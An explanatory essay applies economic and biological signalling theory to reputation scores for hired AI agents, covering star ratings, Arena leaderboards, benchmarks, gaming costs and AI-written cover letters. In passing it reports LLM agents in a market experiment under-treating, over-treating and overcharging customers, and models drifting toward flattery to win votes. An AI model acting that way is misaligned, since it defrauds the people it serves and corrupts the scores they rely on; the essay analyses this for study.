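# When public reputation scores for AI agents are honest signals of quality

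## What reputation scores for AI agents are and what would make them honest

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It may write and run code, search the web, or pay another program for a service. People and companies now hire agents that others operate, and they mostly cannot inspect these agents. A reputation score is a public number or rank that summarises an agent's past behaviour or test results for those who may hire it. Economists and biologists call such indicators signals, and have long studied when a receiver can rely on a signal that the sender wants to raise.

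*AgentReputation* (2026), a proposal for a decentralised marketplace of agents, gives the example of a buyer, either a person or another program, who needs a security audit and has two unfamiliar agents to choose from. Agent α has done 500 debugging tasks with a success rate of 92 per cent, which automated tests confirmed, and ten security tasks, which only automated scanners checked. Agent β is newer and has done 50 debugging tasks at 88 per cent, but also 30 security audits at 85 per cent, which human experts checked. β is the better choice for this job because it has more security experience and its audits were checked by experts. But a system that reduces each record to one number will probably pick α, which has more tasks and a higher success rate overall.

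Nobody in the example cheats. The buyer's mistake is to treat α's score, which is an accurate record of its debugging, as a record of its auditing. The problem gets worse when α's operator (the person or company that controls the agent and profits from it, called its "principal" in economics) knows how buyers choose and can influence the score.

### Three kinds of score

Client ratings come from accounts that have used an agent, or claim to have. The current example is ERC-8004, a standard for public agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 150,000 feedback records in these registries by mid-May 2026. A prospective client or a marketplace can look up an agent's ratings there before hiring it, and the client can add a rating afterwards.

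A preference leaderboard ranks systems by votes between two answers. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena's *How It Works* explains that the names appear only after the vote. AI laboratories and other companies pay Arena for detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue by June 2026. Gamblers use the ranking too. The Polymarket betting market *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* pays out according to which company holds first place.

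A benchmark result is a score on a fixed set of tasks, graded by a fixed method. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The system being tested writes code to resolve each one, and the project's own tests are run on that code. The score is the percentage of tasks for which the code passes. Developers quote results on SWE-bench and its successors when they announce a model, and companies choosing a coding agent compare them.

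These kinds of score overlap. To rank agents that do longer jobs, Arena (2026) replaced paired votes with records of working sessions. Some of those records are opinions, such as whether the user pressed "approve", and some are closer to test results, such as how many commands an agent needs to recover from an error. The origin of a score still matters because it determines whether an operator who wants to raise it has to influence the people who rate, the taste of anonymous voters, or performance on a known list of tasks.

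Operators have a strong reason to raise their agents' scores when the buyers are software. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent delegating part of its work should use reputation scores as a first filter when choosing another agent, and that agents with high reputations should then work under lighter supervision. In experiments with AI shopping agents, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that a higher customer rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of the 17 models it tried, even though customer ratings often track objective measures of product quality poorly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also found that higher ratings make a product more likely to be chosen, but the size of the effect differs widely between models. Both studies concern ordinary products, so it is a guess, though a fairly safe one,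 that software choosing among agents for hire would rely on ratings in a similar way.

### Signals, cheap talk and what "honest" means

In signalling models, the operator is the sender and the buyer is the receiver. The agent's quality, which economists also call its type, is what the buyer cares about and cannot observe before hiring. A signal is something observable that the sender can influence and the receiver uses to infer quality. A reputation score meets this definition because the operator can influence it, by improving the agent or by other means. The fit is a little awkward, since clients, voters or test scripts produce the score rather than the operator.

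An operator can write "completes nine audits out of ten" on a web page whether or not it is true. Economists call such a message cheap talk because it takes no money or effort to send, lying carries no penalty, and the recipient has no way to check it. Cheap talk can still be useful when neither side gains from lying, as when two people trying to meet tell each other where they will be. But the operator of a bad agent does gain from lying and will write the same sentence as the operator of a good one, so the buyer learns nothing from it.

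Asking the agent itself does not help the buyer much. *MarketBench* (2026), which tests agents as bidders for work, found that they are poor at predicting which tasks they can do, how likely they are to succeed, and how much an attempt will cost. An agent's bid can therefore mislead without any intent to deceive, which is one reason *MarketBench* gives for having the marketplace score bids using information from outside the bidder.

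Whether a score does better depends on what operators choose to do once they know how buyers will read it. An equilibrium is a stable situation, in which no operator would gain by aiming for a different score and buyers' beliefs match what operators in fact do. In a separating equilibrium, agents of different quality end up with different scores. The operator of a weak agent could perhaps push it to the top but finds that the climb costs more than it brings in, and so settles for a lower score. Buyers can then read quality off the number. In a pooling equilibrium good and bad agents show the same score, and a buyer who looks at it knows no more than before. (Separation typically rests on a condition called single crossing, that one more step up in score always costs a better agent less than a worse one.)

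Most real markets presumably fall between those where scores carry no information about quality and those where they identify it perfectly. Suppose three in ten agents on an invented registry are good. If every agent has five stars, a five-star agent is good with probability 30 per cent, the same as without stars. If only good agents have five stars, the probability is 100 per cent. If 90 per cent of the good agents and 45 per cent of the bad ones have five stars, then out of a hundred agents, 27 good ones and between 31 and 32 bad ones have the top score. A five-star agent is then good with a probability of about 46 per cent. This is higher than 30 per cent, but a buyer who assumes that five-star agents are good will still be wrong more often than right.

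An honest signal, then, is one from which receivers can correctly infer quality, on average, even though senders want to look good. "Honest" describes the inference, not anyone's character, and biologists apply it to animals that have no thought of telling the truth. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) retells the standard example, the peacock's tail. A large tail is so hard to grow and carry that only a fit bird can have one, so the peahen can rely on it whatever the peacock would prefer her to believe. An unscrupulous operator can therefore have an honest score if faking a better one would cost too much, and a scrupulous operator can have a misleading one, as the case of α showed.

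A reputation score can be honest without being literally right. If every operator inflates its agent's rating by half a star and buyers know it, they can subtract half a star and lose no information. Inflation misleads buyers when it differs between agents and they cannot tell by how much.

### Informing buyers and disciplining operators

Buyers of an agent's services have two problems, and a score can solve one without solving the other. The first is adverse selection, which concerns quality that is already fixed when the buyer arrives. If buyers cannot tell better agents from worse ones, they will pay only for average quality. Operators of good agents may find that price too low and leave, which lowers the average further. George Akerlof described this spiral in 1970 with used cars. A score helps by informing buyers, so that operators of good agents can charge what their agents are worth.

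Moral hazard concerns what the operator does after the buyer has committed. An operator with a capable agent may route the job to a cheaper model or skip the final check, and the buyer may never notice. The score has to deter this through the threat that a poor rating will reduce future work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* relies on this threat when it describes reputation as an asset whose loss would cut an agent's future earnings.

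The online marketplace eBay provided a natural test of the difference in May 2008, when it stopped sellers from answering buyers' complaints with negative feedback of their own. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, observed that the overall quality of the marketplace improved. Bad sellers could have left, or the same sellers could have tried harder. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that sellers with poor ratings before the change tended to do better after it, though still worse than the rest, and that sellers did not leave at a higher rate. So the clearer ratings made sellers behave better but did not drive out the bad ones. Exit is a narrow test, though, since a bad seller might stay and sell less.

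The opposite gap shows up in a simulated job market for AI agents that Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built. Nobody in it can see an agent's skill, but everyone can see its reputation. After each job the platform takes the agent's performance *y*, a number between 0 and 1, and updates two tallies. It shrinks the good tally *r* and the bad tally *s* by a forgetting factor, then adds *y* to *r* and 1 − *y* to *s*. The public score is

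(*r* + *W a*) / (*r* + *s* + *W*),

where *a* is the community's base rate and *W* is the weight which that base rate gets. Set *W* to 1 and the base rate to 0.5, and a newcomer starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.75 after one perfect job. With a forgetting factor of 0.85, which the simulation used in one of its set-ups, old evidence fades so fast that the two tallies together never hold more than about 6.7 jobs' worth. An agent that always performs at 0.9 settles near 0.85.

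The platform measures each performance itself, so clients cannot invent ratings and the score necessarily carries information. Yet agents on a flat fee, who benefited from good work only through later reputation, invested less in training than agents whose pay depended directly on the quality they delivered. Skipping training differs from cutting corners on a job, but buyers would want reputation to discourage both, and in this market it did not discourage skipping training enough.

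*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies behaviour closer to plain fraud. Copies of the language model GPT-5.1 play experts and customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert knows which. In the unregulated version of the market, the expert can under-treat (sell a cheap treatment that will not fix a big problem), over-treat (sell an expensive treatment for a small one), or overcharge (deliver the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one). Letting customers recognise the experts who had treated them before made little difference over 16 rounds. Under-treatment and overcharging often fell slightly, and over-treatment rose.

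Two features of the design limit what the results imply about public scores. Each customer saw only its own history with an expert, so customers could not learn from each other's experience. Everyone also knew which round was the last. A purely selfish expert has no reason to protect its reputation in round 16. Customers expect this, so the expert has no reason to protect it in round 15 either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Standard theory therefore predicted that reputation would have no effect, and Erlei and Meub found little effect. Human subjects in comparable experiments have responded to reputation more consistently.

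### Goodhart's law and optimization pressure

Both jobs become harder once a score is worth money. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked with the money supply in mind that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The usual short form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

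Taken literally, Goodhart's law is too strong. In a separating equilibrium, scores still differ by quality even though every operator wants a high score and has already done whatever is profitable to get one. The law is better taken as a warning about evidence. A correlation between scores and quality before anyone earns money from the scores is weak evidence that the correlation will hold afterwards.

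Optimization pressure here means all effort that raises the score, whatever the motive. Some of it improves the agent, which is what buyers want. Gaming is the part that raises the score without raising quality, and operators are its obvious source. For example, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer may enter several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels and see the results privately before releasing any. If ten variants are equally good, the developer can pick the one with the luckiest votes. Arena treats the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This should remove much of the luck, but not any advantage in pleasing voters that is unrelated to doing the work well.

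Raters can distort scores too. Before eBay's reform, buyers who feared retaliation had a reason to withhold complaints, and ratings stayed higher than their experiences warranted. On an open registry, all the raters may be one person. Ethereum's ERC-8004 specification warns of Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many identities to inflate the reputation of fake agents.

Arena passes some of its users' feedback to developers so that they can build models people like better. If flattery wins votes, a model trained on those votes will drift toward flattery, whether or not anyone at the company wanted that.

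How honest a reputation score is depends on how much of the variation in scores reflects quality once operators respond to the rewards. Testing this requires a second measure of quality that operators could not aim at, such as having experts redo a random sample of each agent's past jobs, and comparing the scores with it before and after buyers began to hire by them. Suppose that at first quality contributes 4 units of variance to the scores and chance contributes 1, so quality accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. Operators then start gaming the scores, some more than others and to a degree unrelated to how good their agents are, which adds another 5 units. Quality now accounts for 40 per cent, although no agent has become worse and the average score has probably gone up.

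## Spence's signaling model and the cost of earning a high score

Whether a score separates good agents from bad ones depends on what it costs each of them to earn. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) worked this out for job applicants whose employer learns how productive they are only after hiring them. Applicants can buy education but cannot change their age. In his main example, education does not make workers more productive, but the employer may still have good reason to pay educated workers more.

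In the example, a worker in Group I is worth 1 to the employer and a worker in Group II is worth 2. A unit of education costs Group I workers 1, counting money, time and effort, and costs Group II workers half as much. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y*\* units belongs to Group II and anyone with less belongs to Group I, and sets wages accordingly. Then workers get either no education or exactly *y*\* units, because no other amount would raise their wage further. A Group I worker who gets *y*\* units ends up with 2 − *y*\*, so they prefer no education and a wage of 1 if *y*\* is above 1. A Group II worker who gets *y*\* units ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. So for any *y*\* between 1 and 2, only Group II workers get the education. The employer finds that the people hired are as productive as their education suggested, and keeps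 the belief.

If education cost both groups the same, any amount worth buying for one would be worth buying for the other. Spence therefore treats a lower cost for the more productive group, Group II, as a precondition of signalling. The signal must also be available in suitable amounts. If education came only in lumps of one or three units, one unit would not set Group II apart, and three would cost its members more than they gained.

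### The cost of a score

For agents, let *B* be what an operator gains when buyers believe that its agent is good instead of bad. Suppose buyers treat a score of *s* as the mark of a good agent. The score separates if reaching *s* costs the good agent's operator at most *B* and the bad agent's operator at least *B*. (At exact equality, assume that operators do what buyers expect.)

The costs of earning a high score include discounted jobs to build up a record, refunds to unhappy clients, computing time for test runs and engineers' wages. A bad agent fails more often, so its operator must pay for more refunds and retries to reach the same average. But that operator can also buy ratings or tune the agent to a known test. It will take the cheapest route, so if faking the score costs less than earning it through work, the operator pays only the cost of faking it.

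If *B* = 60 and each point costs the good agent's operator 1 and the bad agent's operator 3, the good agent's operator will pay for up to 60 points and the bad agent's for up to 20. Any threshold from 20 to 60 therefore separates them. If a gaming tool then cuts the bad agent's cost to 1.1 a point and leaves the good agent's unchanged, the bad agent's operator will pay for up to about 54.5 points, so only thresholds from about 54.5 to 60 still work.

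| Bad agent's cost per point | Thresholds that separate, unlimited scale | Thresholds that separate, scale ends at 50 | Most the good agent's operator can keep, unlimited scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20 to 60 | 20 to 50 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 40 to 60 | 40 to 50 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 50 to 60 | 50 only | 10 |
| 1.1 | 54.5 to 60 | none | 5.5 |

The last column shows that gaming hurts operators of good agents well before separation fails. When each point costs operators of bad agents 1.1, operators of good agents must score 54.5 to deter them from matching the score, which leaves the good agents' operators with 5.5 of the 60 they gain. If three in ten agents are good, as before, and buyers pay in proportion to the chance that an agent is good, every operator would get 18 without scores and spend nothing on signalling. So operators of both kinds would be better off without this score, even though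 it is perfectly honest. Spence showed that the better group can gain from signalling only if the other group's share of the population exceeds the lower unit cost divided by the higher. Good agents must therefore make up less than two-thirds of the total when the costs are 1 and 3, and less than one-eleventh when the costs are 1 and 1.1.

A high score can still signal quality when it becomes less costly to earn. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) argue in *Undermining Mental Proof* that a signal collapses if AI makes its cost the same for both types, but keeps some of its power if AI halves the cost for both. In the example, halving both costs moves the range of separating thresholds from 20–60 to 40–120, so the score still separates the types if the threshold is doubled.

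### Scales that stop

The threshold can't rise above the maximum score. If the scale stops at 50, no threshold separates good agents from bad ones once the bad agent's cost falls below 1.2 per point, because its operator can then reach the top score for less than 60. Halving both original costs twice, to 0.25 and 0.75, is enough to cause this, since separation would then need a score of at least 80. So on a capped scale, a tool that cuts costs for good and bad agents in equal proportion can still destroy the signal.

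Higher stakes can also end separation. With the bad agent's cost back at 3, reaching 50 costs its operator 150, and separation fails as soon as *B* exceeds that. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Signalling* (2005) gives a worked example in which workers can buy one unit of education or none, and the unit costs a low-ability worker 4. If low-ability workers produce 2 and high-ability workers 5.5, a low-ability worker gains 3.5 by pretending to be high-ability, which is less than the unit costs. If high-ability output rises to 12, the gain becomes 10, so everyone who wants the high wage buys the unit and it no longer distinguishes the two types. Two and a half units would be enough to restore separation, but workers can buy only one.

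Star ratings stop at five and benchmark results at 100 per cent. The operator of an excellent agent has no sixth star to earn, even if earning one would be easy. Benchmark developers can in effect raise the limit by releasing a harder test, but rating scales have no equivalent.

A capped score that no longer fully separates good agents from bad may still carry a lot of information. On the earlier scale that ends at 50, with costs of 1 and 1.1 per point, the top score costs a good agent's operator 50 and a bad agent's operator 55. If only good agents had the top score, it would be worth 60, so some bad agents' operators would pay for it too. More bad agents join them until the top score is worth only 55, which happens when 55/60, or about 92 per cent, of top-scoring agents are good. If three in ten agents are good, this takes only about 4 per cent of the bad ones. Economists call this mixture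 a hybrid equilibrium. If better tools reduce the cost of the top score to 30 for bad agents and 25 for good ones, half of the top-scoring agents are bad. If the cost for bad agents falls below 18, all of them get the top score, and the result is pooling.

### More than two grades of quality

Real agents come in more than two grades, and buyers want to rank them. The condition that makes this possible is single crossing. Chen, Ishida and Suen (2020), in *Signaling under Double-Crossing Preferences*, write a sender's payoff as *u*(*a*, *t*, *θ*). Here *a* is the level of the signal, *t* is the sender's reputation (what the market infers its type to be) and *θ* is the true type. The ratio

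*m*(*a*, *t*, *θ*) = −(∂*u*/∂*a*) / (∂*u*/∂*t*)

is the rise in reputation that would just make up for one more unit of signal. Single crossing holds if, at every *a* and *t*, this ratio is smaller for the better of any two types. When the payoff is simply the value of reputation minus the cost of the signal, this is the familiar condition that the next point costs a better agent less. The name comes from a graph of signal against reputation, in which the indifference curves of two types then cross only once.

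The two-type example needed a weaker condition than this, because only the total cost of reaching the threshold mattered. The first ten points could cost a bad agent less than they cost a good one, as long as the later points cost the bad agent enough.

A cap on scores makes them less informative at the top of the scale. In a 2009 model by Navin Kartik, on which Chen and colleagues build, the scale has a limit, and low types separate while high types pool. A five-star scale under pressure could therefore still rank mediocre agents correctly when it no longer distinguishes good agents from excellent ones, which is probably the comparison a careful buyer most wants to make.

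### Which equilibrium to expect

In the example, buyers can set any threshold from 20 to 60 and their expectations will prove correct. If they trust only agents with 50 points, operators of good agents pay for 50 points, and every agent with 50 points turns out to be good. A higher threshold sorts agents no better than a lower one and wastes more money, until at 60 the good agent's operator keeps nothing.

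Pooling can also be self-confirming. Suppose buyers regard any score up to 42 as uninformative. Proving an agent's quality would then cost more than 42, while the gain over the pooled 18 is exactly 42, so no operator tries. Buyers never see a high-scoring agent and have no reason to change their minds. In a second kind of pooling, buyers assume that any agent below a minimum score is bad, so every operator pays to reach it. With the original costs, this minimum can be as high as 6 points, because the bad agent's operator will spend up to 18 to stay in the pool. The gaming tool raises the limit to about 16 points. Spence made the same point about job markets, where a prerequisite can persist although it conveys no information.

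Economists rule out some equilibria with refinements, which restrict what a buyer may reasonably infer from a score that nobody was expected to have. The best known is the Intuitive Criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. Suppose all operators pool at zero and get 18 each, and one agent appears with a score of 15. If the agent were bad, its operator would have spent 45 on the score and would keep only 15 even if buyers were certain it was good, which is less than the 18 from pooling. The operator of a good agent could keep 45. Buyers should therefore conclude that the agent is good, and operators of good agents would then leave the pool. Noldeke and van Damme (1990) report that in Spence's model this reasoning leaves only the separating equilibrium that wastes least. In the example, its threshold is 20.

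Under a stricter refinement called D1, buyers attribute an unexpected score to the type that would gain from it under the widest range of buyer reactions. Given single crossing, this is the better type when the unexpected score is one step above the pool. A pool below the maximum score therefore does not survive D1, because operators of good agents would take the extra step. A pool at the maximum can survive because no higher score is available.

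Both arguments are open to doubt. The threshold of 20 does not depend on how many bad agents there are. If 99 agents in 100 were good, their operators could pool at zero and get 59.4 each, but under the refinement they spend 20 and end up with 40. It is hard to believe that operators would spend this much to expose one bad agent in 100, so the refinements are better evidence of which beliefs are fragile than of which outcome a market will reach.

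### When the best agents stop climbing

Single crossing can also fail on a scale with no upper limit. Chen and colleagues study preferences for which single crossing holds at low levels of the signal and reverses at high ones, so the indifference curves of two types cross twice. One of their examples adds a pass-or-fail test that reveals something about the sender. Reputation matters only to those who fail, and a strong candidate expects to pass, so they have less to gain from further signalling.

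The same could happen if buyers gave agents a trial job before hiring. Suppose one agent passes the trial with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3. If the other constants in Chen and colleagues' formula take simple values, *m* becomes (1 + *aθ*) / (*θ*(1 − *θ*)), where *a* is the score and *θ* is the chance of passing. At a score of 0, the better agent needs 4.2 units of reputation to make up for one more unit of score, and the worse agent needs 4.8. At a score of 1, the better agent needs more than the worse one, 6.7 units compared with 6.2.

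In the equilibria that survive D1, each type below a certain quality chooses a different score, as in the standard model. The scores of the types above it form a cluster, separated by a gap from the scores of the lower types. In some cases, the higher types share scores in pairs, and the pairs furthest apart in quality choose the lowest scores in the cluster. The best agent may then have the same score as the weakest agent in the upper group, while agents between them in quality have the highest scores. Economists call this counter-signalling. Whether AI agents do this is an open question, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that a top agent with a middling score is hiding something.

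### What happened to cover letters

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) shows how cheap AI can affect a signal that depended on being harder for some people to send than for others. It covers about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on the freelancing platform Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. These jobs drew 2.7 million applications, each consisting of a price and a short letter. Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they were tailored to the job. They measured effort as the time from an applicant's first click on the job to the application. This averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the signal never took much effort.

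Applicants' letters were nevertheless informative. A letter one standard deviation better raised an applicant's chances of being hired as much as a $25.67 price cut. Applicants who spent more time on their letters tended to write better ones, and those who were hired were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if they had spent more time. By the spring and summer of 2024, the value of a better letter had fallen to $14.85, and a letter's grade no longer predicted a five-star rating. Among letters written with the AI tool that the platform had introduced in April 2023, those that took more time tended to get lower grades.

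The standard deviation of the letters' grades rose from 3.0 to 4.6, so this was not pooling in the strict sense. But the differences between letters had become much less related to differences between workers.

To estimate who loses when letters stop signalling ability, Galdin and Silbert built a Spence-style model of the market. They assumed that abler workers have lower total and marginal costs of effort, and inferred each worker's ability from their chosen effort and price. They fitted the model only to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated a market in which letters carry no information and everything else stays the same. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. These figures describe a complete loss of signalling, which the market had not reached by 2024. They also don't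 test whether abler workers have lower costs, because the model assumes it. The observed link between effort and finished jobs is better evidence for that assumption.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares how applicants' letters changed after the launch of the platform's tool, with and without access to it, in two categories of work. Only applicants on certain paid plans could use the tool. Access made letters more tailored, and applicants who had written the most generic letters gained most. Across the market, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 per cent, and by 36 per cent even for letters written without the tool. Employers could not see who had used it, so applicants who still wrote their own letters got less credit for them. The study found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs over the five months after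 the launch, which suggests that the early harm was smaller than the simulation of a complete collapse might imply.

Employers turned to the platform's reputation score, which summarises an applicant's past work and reviews. In Cui and colleagues' data, the score's link with replies grew 22 per cent stronger, although its link with job offers did not change. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the value of one standard deviation of reputation rose from 27.96 to 46.24 dollars. Relying on reputation made sense while it was harder to fake than a letter, but it also increased the reward for faking it. Reputation may also have been a poor substitute for letters, because in Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation and the other visible characteristics together account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the ability that letters used to reveal.

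AI does not necessarily help the weaker side more. In Empiricrafting's interview *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill says that generative AI can make signals less informative about skill or more so, depending on who gains from it. In the example, a tool that cut the good agent's cost to 0.5 and left the bad agent's at 3 would widen the separating range to 20–120. But in most of the evidence on letters, AI helps weaker applicants more. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most and made letters less informative. Tools for gaming scores will probably help bad agents more too, since the operator of a good agent has less need to fake a high score.

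### Operators who do not calculate

Spence's model doesn't require operators to calculate *B* and two cost curves before listing an agent, or buyers to know which equilibrium they are in. It would be of little use if it did, because no operator does the calculation and few buyers could name the equilibrium.

Spence described a loop in which employers set wages based on what they have seen so far, applicants respond to the wages, and employers then see how the new hires turn out. The loop is in equilibrium when another round changes nothing, and Spence did not assume that anyone calculates their way there. Operators can get there through losses. An operator who pays 3 a point to raise a bad agent to a threshold of 25 spends 75 to gain 60, and loses 15 each time. Such operators run out of money, or notice that others do better and copy them, so those who remain act as if they had done the calculation.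 Buyers can also learn by trial. The employers in Cui and colleagues' study gave less weight to tailored letters within a month of the tool's launch, and those with recent hiring experience adjusted more.

Learning does not always lead to separation, however. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, model senders and receivers who learn only from their own experience. In their introductory example, a sender can stay out, which pays 0, or send a signal. If the receiver responds well, the signal pays a high type 2 and a low type 1. If the receiver responds badly, the high type loses 2 and the low type loses 3. Both types initially think a bad response is somewhat more likely than a good one. Senders who care only about today's payoff therefore stay out, and they never learn enough to change their minds. Patient senders try the signal, and the high type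 keeps trying for at least as long as the low type because each attempt pays it more. Receivers eventually notice who sends the signal and begin to respond well. For one set of starting beliefs, this happens if senders value the next period's payoff at 92 per cent or more of today's. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017) extends the approach and derives restrictions on beliefs similar to those of divine equilibrium, a refinement closely related to D1. Learning through trial and error therefore gives these refinements some support, at least when senders are patient.

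The loop also depends on buyers learning how good their purchase was. Employers on Freelancer.com could usually see whether the code worked, but the buyer of a security audit may never learn that the agent missed a flaw. In that case, the buyer's beliefs go uncorrected however long the market runs. With a demanding new test for agents, the difficulty is that operators of good agents may decline to pay for it because they expect buyers to ignore the result, so buyers never learn what a good result means. If someone else paid for the first few dozen agents to take the test, that would supply the experiments that impatient operators leave out.

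## The handicap principle and why cheating must cost more than honesty

In Spence's model, the operator of a good agent must pay for the score that proves the agent is good. In the example with costs of 1 and 3 a point, the operator spends at least 20 of the 60 it gains. Biologists have argued for decades about whether signals are reliable because of such payments. If they are, a registry could make its scores more honest just by making them more expensive to earn.

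### Zahavi's two proposals

The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that costs make signals reliable. He wanted to explain why peahens prefer males with long trains, which he thought put the males in danger. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces the idea through his papers. At first he described the train as a test. A weak male with a long train dies young, so a long-trained male that is still alive must be strong. Zahavi called the train a handicap and soon claimed that the same principle explains reliable signals of every kind, even between the cells of one body. He later emphasized waste, arguing that an animal proves it has resources to spare by squandering some of them. Thorstein Veblen had explained the luxuries of the rich in much the same way in the nineteenth century.

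Early critics doubted the handicap principle. John Maynard Smith pointed out that a choosy female's sons inherit the handicap as well as the quality, and in the first mathematical models her choice brought no net benefit. Richard Dawkins remarked that by Zahavi's logic males should evolve with only one leg and one eye. Maynard Smith's objection has a counterpart for agents, since an operator that wastes money to prove its agent's quality has less left for computing time.

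In a 1977 letter, Zahavi suggested instead that males adjust their display to their condition, and that a display of the same size costs a strong male less than a weak one. He later wrote that a reliable signal is "more costly to a cheater than to an honest individual". Penn and Számadó argue that biologists wrongly treated this as a restatement of the handicap principle. Zahavi's later claim requires the cost to differ between senders, but it doesn't require waste.

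### What Grafen's model showed

The handicap principle became respectable in 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model that he said vindicated it. Maynard Smith apologised to Zahavi at a meeting of the Royal Society. In the version that Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, give, a male's fitness is

*w* = *r*⁰·³ × *q*ˢ,

where *q* is his quality, from 0.2 to 0.8, *s* is how much he advertises, and *r* is the female's response, which equals the quality she infers. The second factor is his chance of survival. One unit of advertising leaves the best male with 80 per cent of it and the worst with 20 per cent.

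If the worst male does not advertise, the rest of the equilibrium follows by calculus. The best male advertises 0.59 units, which reduces his survival by about 12 per cent. If the worst male copied him, his mating success would rise by about 52 per cent but his survival would fall by more than 60 per cent, so he does better by staying honest.

The worst male does not cheat because he would lose 60 per cent by doing so. The 12 per cent that the best male loses deters nobody, so the numbers do not support Grafen's conclusion that honesty requires waste and that selection favours the signal because it reduces its bearer's fitness. In the model, better males must lose less from each further step of advertising, which is close to Spence's condition. Penn and Számadó add that Grafen found a loss for honest males only because he assumed that the worst of them lose nothing.

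### Honesty without a price

Lachmann and colleagues showed that honest signals need not cost the sender anything. In their simplest example, a signal costs nothing up to the sender's true quality and is lethal above it, so every sender reports its true quality. Smoother cost functions work almost as well. In a game modelled on Grafen's, the cost to every honest male stayed below 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, or about 1 per cent of his survival. The cost only has to rise steeply around the point where a sender starts to exaggerate.

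Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out which cost functions have this property. A sender of quality *q* asks for an amount *z* of some resource, and *ẑ* is the amount the receiver would give if it could see *q*. The sender's fitness is *B* + *T*. Here *B* is the benefit of the resource, and *T*, the trade-off function, covers everything else that asking for *z* does to the sender. The sender's best request is *ẑ* if

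*T*(*q*, *z*) = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

*B*′ and *B*″ are the first and second derivatives of *B* with respect to *z*, *ε* is any positive number, and the dots stand for any higher-order terms. The term with *B*′ cancels the gain from asking for slightly more. The squared term makes fitness fall on both sides of *ẑ*, so *ẑ* is a peak. *D*(*q*) is the change in an honest sender's fitness from signalling, and a negative value is a cost. Because *D*(*q*) does not depend on *z*, it moves the whole fitness curve up or down without changing which *z* is the peak.

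Suppose an agent's quality justifies 60 jobs a month, each job is worth 1 to the agent's operator, and *ε* is 0.1. The operator considers inflating the agent's score enough to bring in 70 jobs a month.

| *D* | Payoff with the honest score | Payoff with the inflated score | Loss from inflating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −20 (honesty is costly) | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 0 (honesty is free) | 60 | 50 | 10 |
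| +5 (honesty brings a benefit) | 65 | 55 | 10 |

Inflating the score brings in 10 more but costs 20, whatever the value of *D*. In biology, survival and mating success usually multiply rather than add, so the slope terms do depend on *D*. Even then, Számadó and colleagues found honest equilibria with free and even beneficial signals.

The formula describes only small exaggerations. Because the higher-order terms are unrestricted, a very large one might still benefit the operator. The formula also leaves out the option of not participating. If *D* were −70, the operator in the example would do better not to list the agent. Finally, the result shows that honest signals can be free, but it doesn't show that they are free in a given market. Számadó and colleagues point out that two common assumptions, both plausible for many signals, make honest signals costly again: that a larger signal always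 costs more, and that the weakest senders send nothing and bear no cost.

### Listing fees and bought ratings

Suppose a registry gives its top rank to agents with 50 good ratings, and the rank is worth $60 to any operator. A good agent earns its 50 ratings from jobs its operator would have taken anyway, so the rank costs nothing extra. A bad agent earns only 10 good ratings from the same amount of work, so its operator would have to buy the other 40. The rank is an honest signal if ratings sell for $2 each, because the operator won't pay $80 for a rank worth $60, but not if they sell for $1 each, because the operator will pay $40.

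The good agent's operator pays nothing in either case, so what honest operators spend on their scores reveals little about whether the scores are honest. Lachmann and colleagues made the same point about animals and suggested experiments that alter the size of a signal to see what happens to the sender. A registry could do something similar by listing a deliberately poor agent and measuring what it costs to get it to the top.

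The example assumes that clients hire the good agent before it has any ratings. A new agent may have to work at a discount first, which would raise its honest cost above zero.

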